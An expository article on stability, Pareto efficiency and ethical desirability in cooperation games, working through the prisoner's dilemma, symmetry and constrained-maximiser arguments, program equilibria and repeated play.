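# Stability, Pareto Efficiency and Ethical Desirability in Cooperation Games

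## Three tests for the outcome of a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. When two firms set prices, for example, neither can work out its best price without some idea of what the other will charge. A cooperation game is a game in which the players could do well together, but each may have a reason not to do their part.

We can judge the outcome of a cooperation game by asking whether it will hold, whether everybody could have done better, and whether it is morally good. Game theorists have exact definitions for the first two properties, stability and Pareto efficiency, but ethical desirability needs a moral standard from outside the theory. The three are easy to confuse because "the best outcome" can mean any of them in ordinary speech. In the prisoner's dilemma, probably the most famous game in game theory, an outcome can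 pass one test and fail another, and the game is small enough to check every claim by hand.

### The prisoner's dilemma

*Game Theory Week 1* (Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham) defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player prefers that outcome. A strategy is a full plan that specifies what the player will choose at every point where they have to make a choice. If the players each choose only once, at the same time, a player's strategy is that one choice.

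Call the players Row and Column. Each can cooperate or defect. In every cell of the table Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have customary names. T (temptation) is 5, for defecting on a cooperator. R (reward) is 3, for mutual cooperation, and P (punishment) is 1, for mutual defection. S (the sucker's payoff) is 0, for cooperating with a defector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines a prisoner's dilemma as any symmetric game of this shape with T > R > P > S, so 5, 3, 1 and 0 are one choice among many.

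The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence on a lesser charge. Silence is cooperation with the other robber, and confession is defection.

The dilemma can also arise without crime, in any trade that nobody can enforce. The same encyclopedia entry describes Bill, who has a blue cap and would like a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would like a blue one. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap without knowing the other's decision. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If they swap, both get 3, and if both keep their caps, both get 1. If only one hands over a cap, that person ends up with 0 and the other with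 4. These payoffs match the table above, except that the temptation is 4 instead of 5.

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff given the other player's choice. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is her best reply either way, which makes it a dominant strategy, meaning one that is better whatever the others do. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

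Row only has to know her own payoffs to reach this conclusion. She does not have to guess what Column will do, believe that he is rational, or know his payoffs. A promise from Column would not change her reasoning either, because defection is her best reply even if he keeps his word. It matters here that nobody can enforce an agreement. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, call a game cooperative in the technical sense when some mechanism, such as courts, can hold players to their agreements, and note that without one, only certain agreements can last.

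### Stability

An agreement can last only if nobody has a reason to break it. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, gave the general definition. A combination of strategies, one for each player, is an equilibrium point, now called a Nash equilibrium, if each strategy is a best reply to the others. No player can then gain by changing strategy alone. Holt and Roth suggest testing for this by having all the players announce their strategies at the same moment and seeing whether anybody wants to reconsider.

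The four cells are quick to check.

- From 3, 3, Row can switch to defection and move from 3 to 5. Column can do the same. The outcome is not stable.
- From 0, 5, Row can switch to defection and move from 0 to 1. Not stable.
- From 5, 0, Column can switch to defection and move from 0 to 1. Not stable.
- From 1, 1, whoever switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Stable.

Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. It is strict, meaning that a player who deviates unilaterally does worse.

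"Stable" here means only that no player would gain by moving alone. Row and Column would both gain if they could leave mutual defection together, but the definition ignores that possibility. Game theorists have stronger notions of stability, which are especially useful in repeated games. An equilibrium also doesn't have to be what people actually do. Holt and Roth describe three ways to read it: as advice that stays good for each player if the others take theirs, as a possible resting point for people who keep adjusting to one another, and as a self-enforcing agreement. They also point out that people in experiments often manage to cooperate to some degree. In such cases, the concept is useful for showing where cooperation will be hard to keep up because somebody always has an incentive to leave it.

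Nash also proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise among their strategies. The theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium is unique or that the players will like it.

The prisoner's dilemma began as a challenge to Nash's idea. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American organisation that recruited academics to study military strategy, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times to find out whether people would settle on the equilibrium. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw their payoffs on a blackboard at RAND and made up the story of the prisoners for a talk to psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005) dates Tucker's handout to May 1950 and gives its title as "A Two-Person Dilemma". Many accounts credit Tucker with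 the name "prisoner's dilemma", but it seems to have first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash's 1950 dissertation also includes a game with this structure, as the second of six examples, but he drew no special attention to it. Raiffa, who came up with the same game at about the same time, later suggested that economists had probably known long before 1950 that dominant strategies could lead to a result that was bad for everyone.

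### Pareto efficiency

Pareto efficiency, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, makes the idea of "bad for everyone" precise. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one player better off and no player worse off. An outcome is Pareto-efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no Pareto improvement on it is possible.

Of the twelve possible moves between the four cells, only the move from 1, 1 to 3, 3 is a Pareto improvement. Every other move makes at least one player worse off. Mutual cooperation is efficient because Row can get more than 3 only by taking 5 and leaving Column with 0, and the same holds with the roles reversed.

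The cell in which Row defects on a cooperating Column is also efficient, even though Column gets 0, because Row gets 5 there and would get less in any other cell. By the same reasoning, the cell in which Column exploits Row is efficient. Three of the four outcomes therefore pass the test, including the two in which one player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The outcome that fails, mutual defection, is the only stable one, which Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham call the paradox of the prisoner's dilemma in *Pareto Optimality*.

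Efficiency is therefore a reason to leave mutual defection, but it does not single out mutual cooperation as the best result. If someone defends cooperation purely because it is efficient, an exploiter could defend exploitation with the same argument. Mutual cooperation is, however, the only cell that two players at 1, 1 would both accept in exchange. This depends on where they start. Two players at 5, 0 have no Pareto improvement available, since Row would lose 2 points by moving to 3, 3, however much Column gained.

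The Pareto test is undemanding because payoffs record only how each player ranks and weighs outcomes, with no common unit between players. In *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) ask the reader to imagine receiving every player's payoff as money, each in a different currency, without knowing the exchange rates. Ten units of one currency and three of another are better than nine and three, but it is impossible to say whether they are better than nine and four. The Pareto test makes only the first kind of comparison, so it leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked, such as 5, 0 and 3, 3.

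In the running example, the outcome with the largest total payoff depends on the exchange rate between the players' payoffs. Multiplying all of Column's payoffs by 10 does not change his preferences, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium and the only inefficient cell. But the largest total moves from mutual cooperation, where the sum is now 3 + 30 = 33, to the cell in which Column exploits Row, where it is 0 + 50 = 50.

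Mutual cooperation may not be efficient if players can randomise. If T is high enough, two players can each do better on average by cooperating most of the time than by always cooperating, because occasionally getting T more than makes up for occasionally getting S. With T = 7 and the other payoffs unchanged, two players who each cooperate independently with probability 5/6 expect about 3.08 apiece, slightly more than the 3 from certain cooperation. In a symmetric game, the condition that rules this out is R ≥ (T + S)/2. The running example satisfies it, since 3 is more than 2.5, so mutual cooperation stays efficient even when players can randomise.

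### Ethical desirability

An outcome is ethically desirable if it is good by a stated moral standard. The word "stated" matters, because reasonable standards disagree, and neither stability nor efficiency can stand in for one. These are the standards that matter most in cooperation games:

- **Total welfare:** the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, as utilitarians hold.
- **The worst off:** the best outcome is the one in which the player with the least has the most.
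- **Fairness:** the players should get equal shares, or shares in proportion to what each contributed or can justly claim.
- **Rights:** nobody should reach an outcome by force, fraud or a broken promise, whatever the numbers.
- **Effects on outsiders:** the gains and losses of people who are not players count as well.

We can read the sum and the lowest payoff from the table if we assume that a point for Row is worth as much as a point for Column. This assumption is both moral and empirical, and it is not part of the game.

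| Outcome | Payoffs | Stable | Pareto-efficient | Total | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | no | yes | 6 | 3 |
| Only Column defects | 0, 5 | no | yes | 5 | 0 |
| Only Row defects | 5, 0 | no | yes | 5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | yes | no | 2 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation ranks first both by total welfare and by the welfare of the worst-off player, and its equal shares also satisfy fairness as equality. The standards differ on the other outcomes. Total welfare is much higher under exploitation (5) than under mutual defection (2), but the worst-off player gets 1 under mutual defection and 0 under exploitation. Equality also favours mutual defection. An inefficient outcome (mutual defection) can therefore be morally better than an efficient one (exploitation) by standards that many people hold.

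Rights are harder to take into account, because the payoffs do not show how the players came to their choices. Column may end up with 0 in the same cell either because Row broke a promise to him or because he knowingly gave her the gain.

Counting the interests of outsiders can reverse the ranking. In the story, mutual silence is the good outcome for the two bank robbers because they get off with token sentences, but the bank and its customers might well prefer that both confess. Holt and Roth mention firms that undercut one another until the price falls to cost, which is mutual defection among the firms but benefits their customers. "Cooperate" only means making a move that helps the other player, and whether that move deserves praise depends on who else it affects.

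### Payoffs and money

All of this takes the payoffs as given. The consequence of a game may be a cash prize, the fact of winning, or a feeling of guilt, but game theorists work only with the players' evaluation of it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains. A payoff includes everything the player cares about, including other people, though readers often mistake it for money or selfish gain. Pechoucek (2010) warns in *Introduction to Game Theory from Multi-Agent System Perspective* that when game theorists call a player self-interested, they do not mean that the player wants to hurt others.

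A common reaction to the dilemma is "I would cooperate, because I would feel awful about cheating." Somebody who says this is describing a different game. Suppose the 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the table are dollars, and suppose that each player values a dollar for the other at some fraction *w* of a dollar for herself or himself. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. A little algebra gives three ranges:

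- If *w* is below 1/4, defection is still dominant, and the players are still in a prisoner's dilemma in spite of caring a little about each other.
- If *w* is between 1/4 and 2/3, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. The two stable outcomes are then the lopsided ones, in which one player walks off with the 5 dollars and the other puts up with it.
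- If *w* is above 2/3, cooperation is dominant and the dilemma has gone.

So the same dollar amounts can produce quite different games. This is a reason to interpret experiments cautiously, because researchers control the money but can only infer the payoffs. A person who cooperates in a game played for money may have a dominant strategy and not be playing it, or may not have one.

Prisoner's dilemmas can also arise among people who aren't selfish. They require players whose aims differ in the right way, but those aims can be generous or brave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives an old example, which some commentators find in Plato, of a soldier in a line waiting for an attack. His contribution will hardly matter if the line holds, and he will die for nothing if it breaks. Each soldier would prefer that they all stand and fight, but each can see that he does better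 to run whichever way the battle goes. An army of brave men may therefore flee before the enemy moves.

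## What theory shows about the game played once

### Why defection dominates

Row does better by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma whatever she believes about Column. Let *x* be the probability, in her opinion, that he cooperates. Defecting gives her 5*x* + 1(1 − *x*) on average, and cooperating gives her 3*x* + 0(1 − *x*). The difference in favour of defection is

(5 − 3)*x* + (1 − 0)(1 − *x*) = 1 + *x*.

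A probability cannot be negative, so Row gains at least 1 point by defecting. In any other prisoner's dilemma, Row gains (T − R)*x* + (P − S)(1 − *x*) by defecting, which is always positive because T > R and P > S. The same calculation applies to Column.

Trusting Column does not give Row a reason to cooperate, because with these payoffs she gains most from defecting, 2 points, when she is certain that Column will cooperate. How she arrived at *x* does not matter either.

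In other games with bad stable outcomes, a player has to reason about what the other will do. Suppose Column's temptation payoff were 2 instead of 5, so that he would rather cooperate if Row cooperates. He would no longer have a dominant strategy. To conclude that Row will defect and that he should too, he would have to know her payoffs and expect her to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma.

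The Traveler's Dilemma takes a much longer chain of reasoning than the prisoner's dilemma, where each player needs only one step and doesn't have to rely on the other's reasoning. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a version in which two suppliers each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their half of a service, and the service is only as good as the worse half. Each supplier gets the lower of the two numbers, plus 4 if they alone chose it, or plus 2 if both chose the same number. Both get 9 if both choose 7, but a supplier who drops to 6 gets 10. The best reply to 6 is 5, the best reply to 5 is 4, and so on down to the only equilibrium, where both choose 0 and get 2. A supplier who doubts that the other will reason all the way down has a good reason to choose a higher quality.

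The proof depends on the players having only two choices. If either player can also call the game off, leaving both with 2, Row's best reply to a defector is to call it off, since defecting would give Row only 1. Defection is then no longer dominant, and mutual defection is no longer stable. But the players still don't reach 3, 3. It is stable for both to call the game off, which leaves each with 2 instead of 3.

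The proof also assumes that *x* is the same whether Row cooperates or defects, meaning that Column's choice does not vary with hers. The best-known arguments for cooperating in a single game all rest on disputing this assumption or finding a way to make it false.

### How unusual the dilemma is

In 1966 Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer classified the games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. There are 78 such games if we ignore how the rows, columns and players are labeled. Rapoport and Guyer sorted them into ten categories by properties such as dominance, equilibrium and efficiency. According to *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), the prisoner's dilemma is the only game in the category "strongly stable with deficient equilibrium".

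Suppose both players have a dominant strategy, D, and some outcome is better for both than D, D. A player who switches from D alone does worse, so the better outcome must be C, C, where both switch. Each player therefore ranks C, C above D, D. Because D is dominant, each also prefers defecting on a cooperator to C, C, and prefers D, D to cooperating with a defector. The ranking must therefore be T > R > P > S for both players.

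By a count of the tables, both players have a dominant strategy in 21 of the 78 games, and in all of these except the dilemma the dominant strategies lead to an efficient result. Allowing ties raises the number of games to 726, and a few near relatives of the dilemma then share its inefficient result, such as the game in which P and S are equal and defection is never worse than cooperation but only sometimes better. These figures count payoff rankings, and people may meet some rankings far more often than others. The dilemma's ranking is rare among the 78 games, but Bill and Rose's trade in caps has it, and so does any exchange of goods in which each side could keep its own and nobody can enforce delivery.

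### The symmetry argument

Suppose Column is an exact replica of Row and always does what she does. Only two outcomes are possible: both cooperate (3, 3) or both defect (1, 1). Row prefers the first, so she should cooperate. The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended an argument of this kind in 1977. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named it superrationality and dropped the replica. In his version, two equally rational players who face the same problem must reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that is better when both choose it.

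The argument does not need a perfect match. Let *s* be the probability that Column does the same as Row, whichever she chooses. Cooperating then gives her 3*s* on average. Defecting gives her 5(1 − *s*) + 1*s*, which is 5 − 4*s*. Cooperation comes out ahead if 3*s* > 5 − 4*s*, that is, if *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The general condition is

*s*/(1 − *s*) > (T − S)/(R − P).

Unlike in the dominance proof, the probability that Column cooperates now depends on Row's choice. It is *s* if she cooperates and 1 − *s* if she defects. Under evidential decision theory, which uses this way of calculating, a person should choose the action that would be the best news, given everything the action indicates about the world.

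Under causal decision theory, a person should consider only what an action brings about, so the calculation is a mistake. Row's choice may be good evidence about Column's, but it doesn't affect his choice because they are in separate cells. She is better off defecting whether he cooperates or defects.

Philosophers know this dispute best from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A clear box holds a thousand dollars. An opaque box holds a million if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. Taking both gets you a thousand dollars more whatever is in the opaque box, but people who take only the opaque box tend to leave with a million. David Lewis pointed out that a prisoner's dilemma between similar players is a pair of Newcomb problems. Cooperating amounts to leaving the thousand dollars, and each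 player's opaque box is full if the other cooperates. With these amounts, the evidential calculation favours cooperation whenever *s* exceeds 50.05%, so even a very slight resemblance between the players would be enough. Some philosophers, including Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, think the two puzzles differ in important ways.

Hofstadter's version has an extra difficulty. Even if two perfectly rational players will choose alike, it doesn't follow that they will both cooperate, because they would also be choosing alike if they both followed the dominance argument and defected. To get from "we will do the same" to "we will cooperate", Row has to treat her own choice as settling what rational players do, and causal theorists reject that step.

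The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the formal models have grown more sophisticated and that each view still has committed supporters. Even if the evidential side is right, mutual cooperation between replicas is not a Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only her own strategy, but Row would gain by defecting while Column cooperated, since she would get 5. The symmetry argument is about which choice is rational, and it does not make cooperation stable in the sense used here.

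The argument has little bearing on most people's lives, but Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the situation is ordinary for software, since programs get copied and two people may well use copies of the same one to act for them. For players who are similar but not identical, *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* adds a second way of sorting games, by whether the players' beliefs about their similarity can affect their choices. The threshold of 5/7 puts the prisoner's dilemma among the games where such beliefs can.

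### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked which of two dispositions benefits a person more. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action that gives him the most, so he defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return and defects against everyone else. According to McClennen's summary in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009), Gauthier concluded that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to go along with a fair cooperative scheme, even when another action would give more.

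The conditions have to do with how well people can read one another. If dispositions were invisible, a constrained maximiser could never tell whom to cooperate with. If they were fully visible, she would cooperate with her own kind and nobody could exploit her. Gauthier assumed something in between, which he called translucency. Three probabilities describe it:

- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
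- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other, and so cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for her own kind, and he exploits her.

In all other meetings both sides defect and get 1. A constrained maximiser gets 3 instead of 1 with probability *rp*, and 0 instead of 1 with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. Her average is 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximiser gets 5 instead of 1 with probability *rq*, so his average is 1 + 4*rq*. Hers is higher if 2*rp* > 4*rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*, and dividing by 2*rq* gives

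*p*/*q* > 2 + 0.5(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, *p* has to be more than 2.5 times *q*. If nearly everybody is one, twice *q* is enough. If only one person in ten is, *p* has to be more than 6.5 times *q*, because most of the people a constrained maximiser meets would exploit her.

Suppose that each person reads a stranger's disposition correctly with probability *d*, independently of whether the stranger reads them correctly. Then *p* is *d*² and *q* is 1 − *d*, and in an evenly split population constraint gives the higher expected payoff once *d* is above about 77%. This leaves out cases where one constrained maximiser recognises another who fails to recognise her, so that she cooperates and the other defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) adds this accidental exploitation to Gauthier's model. With the payoffs used here it helps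 Gauthier's case, because the two players get 5 and 0, an average of 2.5, instead of the 1 each would get from mutual defection. The accuracy needed falls to about 68%.

But Franssen also argued that Gauthier had not shown constraint to be a rational strategic choice. The calculation takes *r* as given. It therefore suits a single newcomer who joins a population of people following fixed rules. If the others are rational too, they are also choosing their dispositions, and *r* depends on what they choose. We can see what difference this makes by writing down the game in which two players choose dispositions. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, the average payoffs are these:

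| | Column is constrained | Column is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Row is constrained** | 2.6, 2.6 | 0.8, 1.8 |
| **Row is straightforward** | 1.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

This game has two stable outcomes: both players are constrained, or both are straightforward. If Column is constrained, Row does better to be constrained too (2.6 against 1.8). If he is straightforward, she does better to be straightforward (1 against 0.8). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to be constrained or straightforward does better on average by being constrained (1.7 against 1.4). This is Gauthier's condition with *r* equal to one half. A more pessimistic player may reasonably choose to be straightforward. So the argument shows that a society of constrained maximisers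 could last if *p* is more than twice *q*, but not that rational people who start out distrusting each other would ever form one.

Another problem is that someone who has sensibly become a constrained maximiser would still get 5 by defecting this once against another constrained maximiser. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have this disposition, then the choices that express it are rational too. Many philosophers doubt this, because it can be rational to make yourself into a person who does irrational things. For example, a reputation for flying into a rage may protect you from bullies, but that does not make the rage a sensible response when it comes. Gauthier later stopped defending cooperation in these terms.

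### Binmore's reply

In *Playing Fair* (1994), the economist Ken Binmore rejected both lines of argument because, he argued, they change the game. If Column has to do whatever Row does, Row is choosing between 3 and 1 by herself and has no opponent. If people can see each other's dispositions before they act, they are really playing the game in the table of dispositions, where cooperation needs no special theory of rationality. In the prisoner's dilemma proper, each player chooses independently and the payoffs already include whatever the player cares about, so someone who cooperates is choosing what she likes less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Binmore and the economist Robert Sugden among those who hold that the problem of reaching cooperation in a true prisoner's dilemma would have no solution. It suggests the stag hunt as a better model of situations where cooperation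 is difficult but possible.

Binmore is right about the game as defined. An evidential decision theorist can still say that two similar players are in that game, with independent moves and ordinary payoffs, and that their choices are merely correlated. Gauthier can't object as easily, since translucency adds something that the original payoff table lacks. But his argument loses little if we describe it Binmore's way, because people who seem stuck in a prisoner's dilemma would be glad to find that they are in a stag hunt.

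Players can sometimes arrange to cooperate even when the game will be played only once. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of nuclear disarmament, in which two countries take turns destroying warheads in small, verifiable steps, so that both have a reason to continue at every stage. Such a schedule does not always exist, and finding out whether one does is computationally hard in general.

### Programs that read each other

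A more exact way to make Column's choice depend on Row's is to let the players act through computer programs. Preston McAfee described the idea in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Moshe Tennenholtz named it program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code as input and either cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

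Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate the use of this with two charitable funds that each have $10,000 left to give. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent cleaning up its own town at 3. If neither cares about the other's town, they get 30,000 units each by both giving locally and 40,000 each by both giving to the climate. A fund that gives locally while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both funds would like to be able to make their donation depend on the other's.

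The simplest program that does this, which later writers call CliqueBot, compares the other program with itself. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. When Row and Column both hand it in, they get 3 each. If Row hands in anything else, Column's copy defects, and the most she can get is 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable, though the game is played once and the payoffs are unchanged. In the original game, a promise from Column was no use to Row because he could keep or break it whatever she did. CliqueBot cooperates only if her program is identical to it, and she can check this by reading the code.

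CliqueBot's weakness is that it requires the other program's code to match its own exactly, although the players care about how that program will act. An extra space in one copy makes both defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine somebody from a different community writing a slightly different CliqueBot. The two versions would defect on each other, even though both programmers wanted to cooperate. The two charities would have the same problem, since each fund's program is likely to contain code for its own causes.

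One remedy is a program that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

1. If there is a proof of X, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes X true.
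2. The proof system can establish step 1 for itself. It can therefore prove the sentence "if X is provable, then X is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this sentence about X can also prove X.
4. So a proof of X exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

Two such programs can cooperate even if they are written quite differently. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit them, because there is no proof that a defector will cooperate. Real programs cannot search forever, so in 2019 Andrew Critch worked out a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. It cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Where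 an outcome depends on an open question about how long a proof must be, the paper's theorem states that dependence.

Cooper and colleagues point out that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do. A program can still simulate it, though. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, say 1%, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. Two such programs would simulate each other forever if it weren't for the 1% chance, which means that one of the simulations eventually cooperates outright and every program above it in the chain copies that choice.

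This too is stable in the running example. Suppose Row submits a program that defects with some small probability *y*. Defecting on a cooperator earns Row 5 instead of 3, an average gain of about 2*y*. But with probability (1 − ε)*y*, Column's program runs Row's, gets a defection and defects as well, and Row loses 3 points. The average loss outweighs the gain if ε is less than 1/3. A program that always defects does even worse, averaging 1.04 when ε is 1%.

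All these programs see everything about each other, and real players rarely do. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponent. If that information doesn't depend on the opponent's program, the game reduces to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where only defection is stable. In their experiments, giving the programs more information allowed equilibria to sustain more cooperation.

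Programs can sustain cooperation, but they don't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by replacing only their own. There are many equilibria between mutual defection and full cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that a combination of average payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if the players can produce it by choosing or randomising independently, and if each gets at least as much as the others could hold them down to. In the running example that minimum is 1, because a player can always defect.

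Suppose Row's program cooperates with probability 0.4 and Column's always cooperates, but each defects if the other player's program differs from the one it is written to match. Row averages 4.2 and Column 1.2. The arrangement is stable, because Column would get at most 1 if he submitted a different program. It is also Pareto-efficient, because any change that raised Column's payoff would lower Row's. By most standards of fairness, it is much worse than both players getting 3. A theorem with nearly the same conditions shows that repeating the game allows a similar range of stable outcomes.

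Exact matching makes such arrangements easy to sustain. Cooper and colleagues found that the range of outcomes the more robust programs can sustain depends on whether they share a source of random numbers. Oesterheld's program can fail with three players, because each simulation starts nearly two more on average and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues fixed this by having the programs read from a shared random sequence how many layers of simulation to run. These programs can sustain almost every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem, for any number of players. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain all of those outcomes, and nobody yet knows exactly which ones it can.

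## What theory shows about the game played repeatedly

A program that can read Row's program can make its choice depend on hers. Players of a repeated game can do something similar much more simply, because each can see what the other did last time. If one player defects, the other may punish the defection in a later round. Whether this is enough to make cooperation stable depends first on whether the players know when the last round will come.

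### A known last round

Long before anyone formulated the prisoner's dilemma, David Hume imagined two neighbouring farmers in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but the farmer who must help first knows that his neighbour will have no reason to return the favour once his own corn is harvested. So he doesn't help, his neighbour doesn't help him the next day, and both lose their harvests.

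The farmer works out what will happen at the end and uses that to decide what to do at the beginning. Game theorists call this backward induction. Suppose Row and Column know they will play exactly ten rounds.

1. In round 10 there is no future left to protect. The players are in the one-shot game, and both defect.
2. In round 9 both know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now. Nothing they do can change the future, so they defect again.
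3. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1.

The players get 10 points each instead of 30, and playing a thousand rounds would not help. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that in every equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length, both players defect in every round. But if a different one-shot game has two equilibria, the players can choose between them in the last few rounds as a reward or penalty, which can support cooperation in earlier rounds.

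People who play long games of fixed length mostly don't defect until near the end, so philosophers and economists have looked for the assumption at fault. An obvious candidate is the assumption that each player will keep believing the other is rational whatever happens. Even if Row and Column have cooperated for eight rounds, Row must still be certain that Column will defect in round 9. Some philosophers think the assumptions defeat themselves, because Row would do better by acting "irrationally" if cooperating could make Column doubt her rationality and so get him to cooperate for most of the game.

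A small doubt about how the other player will behave is enough to restore cooperation. Grim trigger is the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects once, then defecting forever. Suppose each player thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is committed to grim trigger no matter what. With *n* rounds left, a player who defects now gets at most 5 + (*n* − 1). A player who follows grim trigger gets 3*n* if the other is committed to it, and at worst *n* − 1 if not. Following grim trigger is better on average when *n* is at least 25. A game of 100 rounds therefore has an equilibrium in which two calculating players cooperate for at least the first 76.

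David Kreps and colleagues introduced this kind of explanation in 1982. The calculation above follows one of Fudenberg and Maskin's proofs. They also showed that the explanation is compatible with almost any average payoffs that would be possible if the game had no end, depending on which strategy the players suspect each other of following.

Cooperation also survives if players ignore small gains. Against grim trigger, the best strategy over 100 rounds is to cooperate 99 times and then defect, which earns 302 points instead of 300. A player who doesn't care about 2 points in 300 has no reason to start the unravelling. Other theorists model the players as simple machines that cannot count the rounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash anticipated all three ideas in half a page of comments on Flood and Dresher's hundred-round experiment. The same entry adds that each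 approach also allows equilibria with hardly any cooperation, and that it is a little sad to explain cooperation by what people don't know or cannot compute.

### An open-ended game

Nash's comments also mention a simpler way out, which is to have no known last round. After every round, the game continues with the same probability. We can write this probability as the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It makes no difference to the mathematics whether δ is below 1 because the game may stop or because the players are impatient. Three points next round are worth 3δ now, three points the round after are worth 3δ², and three points in every round from now on are worth

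3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If δ is a continuation probability of 0.75, the game lasts four rounds on average, but the players never know whether the current round is the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that this is why people are more courteous in villages than in big cities, and why customers tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones.

To use backward induction, people need to know when their dealings will effectively end, not just that they will end. A shopkeeper and a customer can be sure that they won't be trading in a thousand years. But to reason backward, they would have to identify the particular day on which the chance of further business becomes too small to keep them cooperating, and each would have to expect the other to have identified the same day. Real shopkeepers and customers can't do this.

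Now suppose Column plays grim trigger. If Row does the same, they cooperate throughout and she gets 3/(1 − δ). If she defects, she gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, if δ ≥ 0.5.

Row gains 2 points at once by defecting and loses 2 points in every later round. At δ = 0.5, those later losses are worth 2 points today. The general threshold for δ is (T − R)/(T − P). Row cannot do better by waiting to defect, since she would face the same comparison then.

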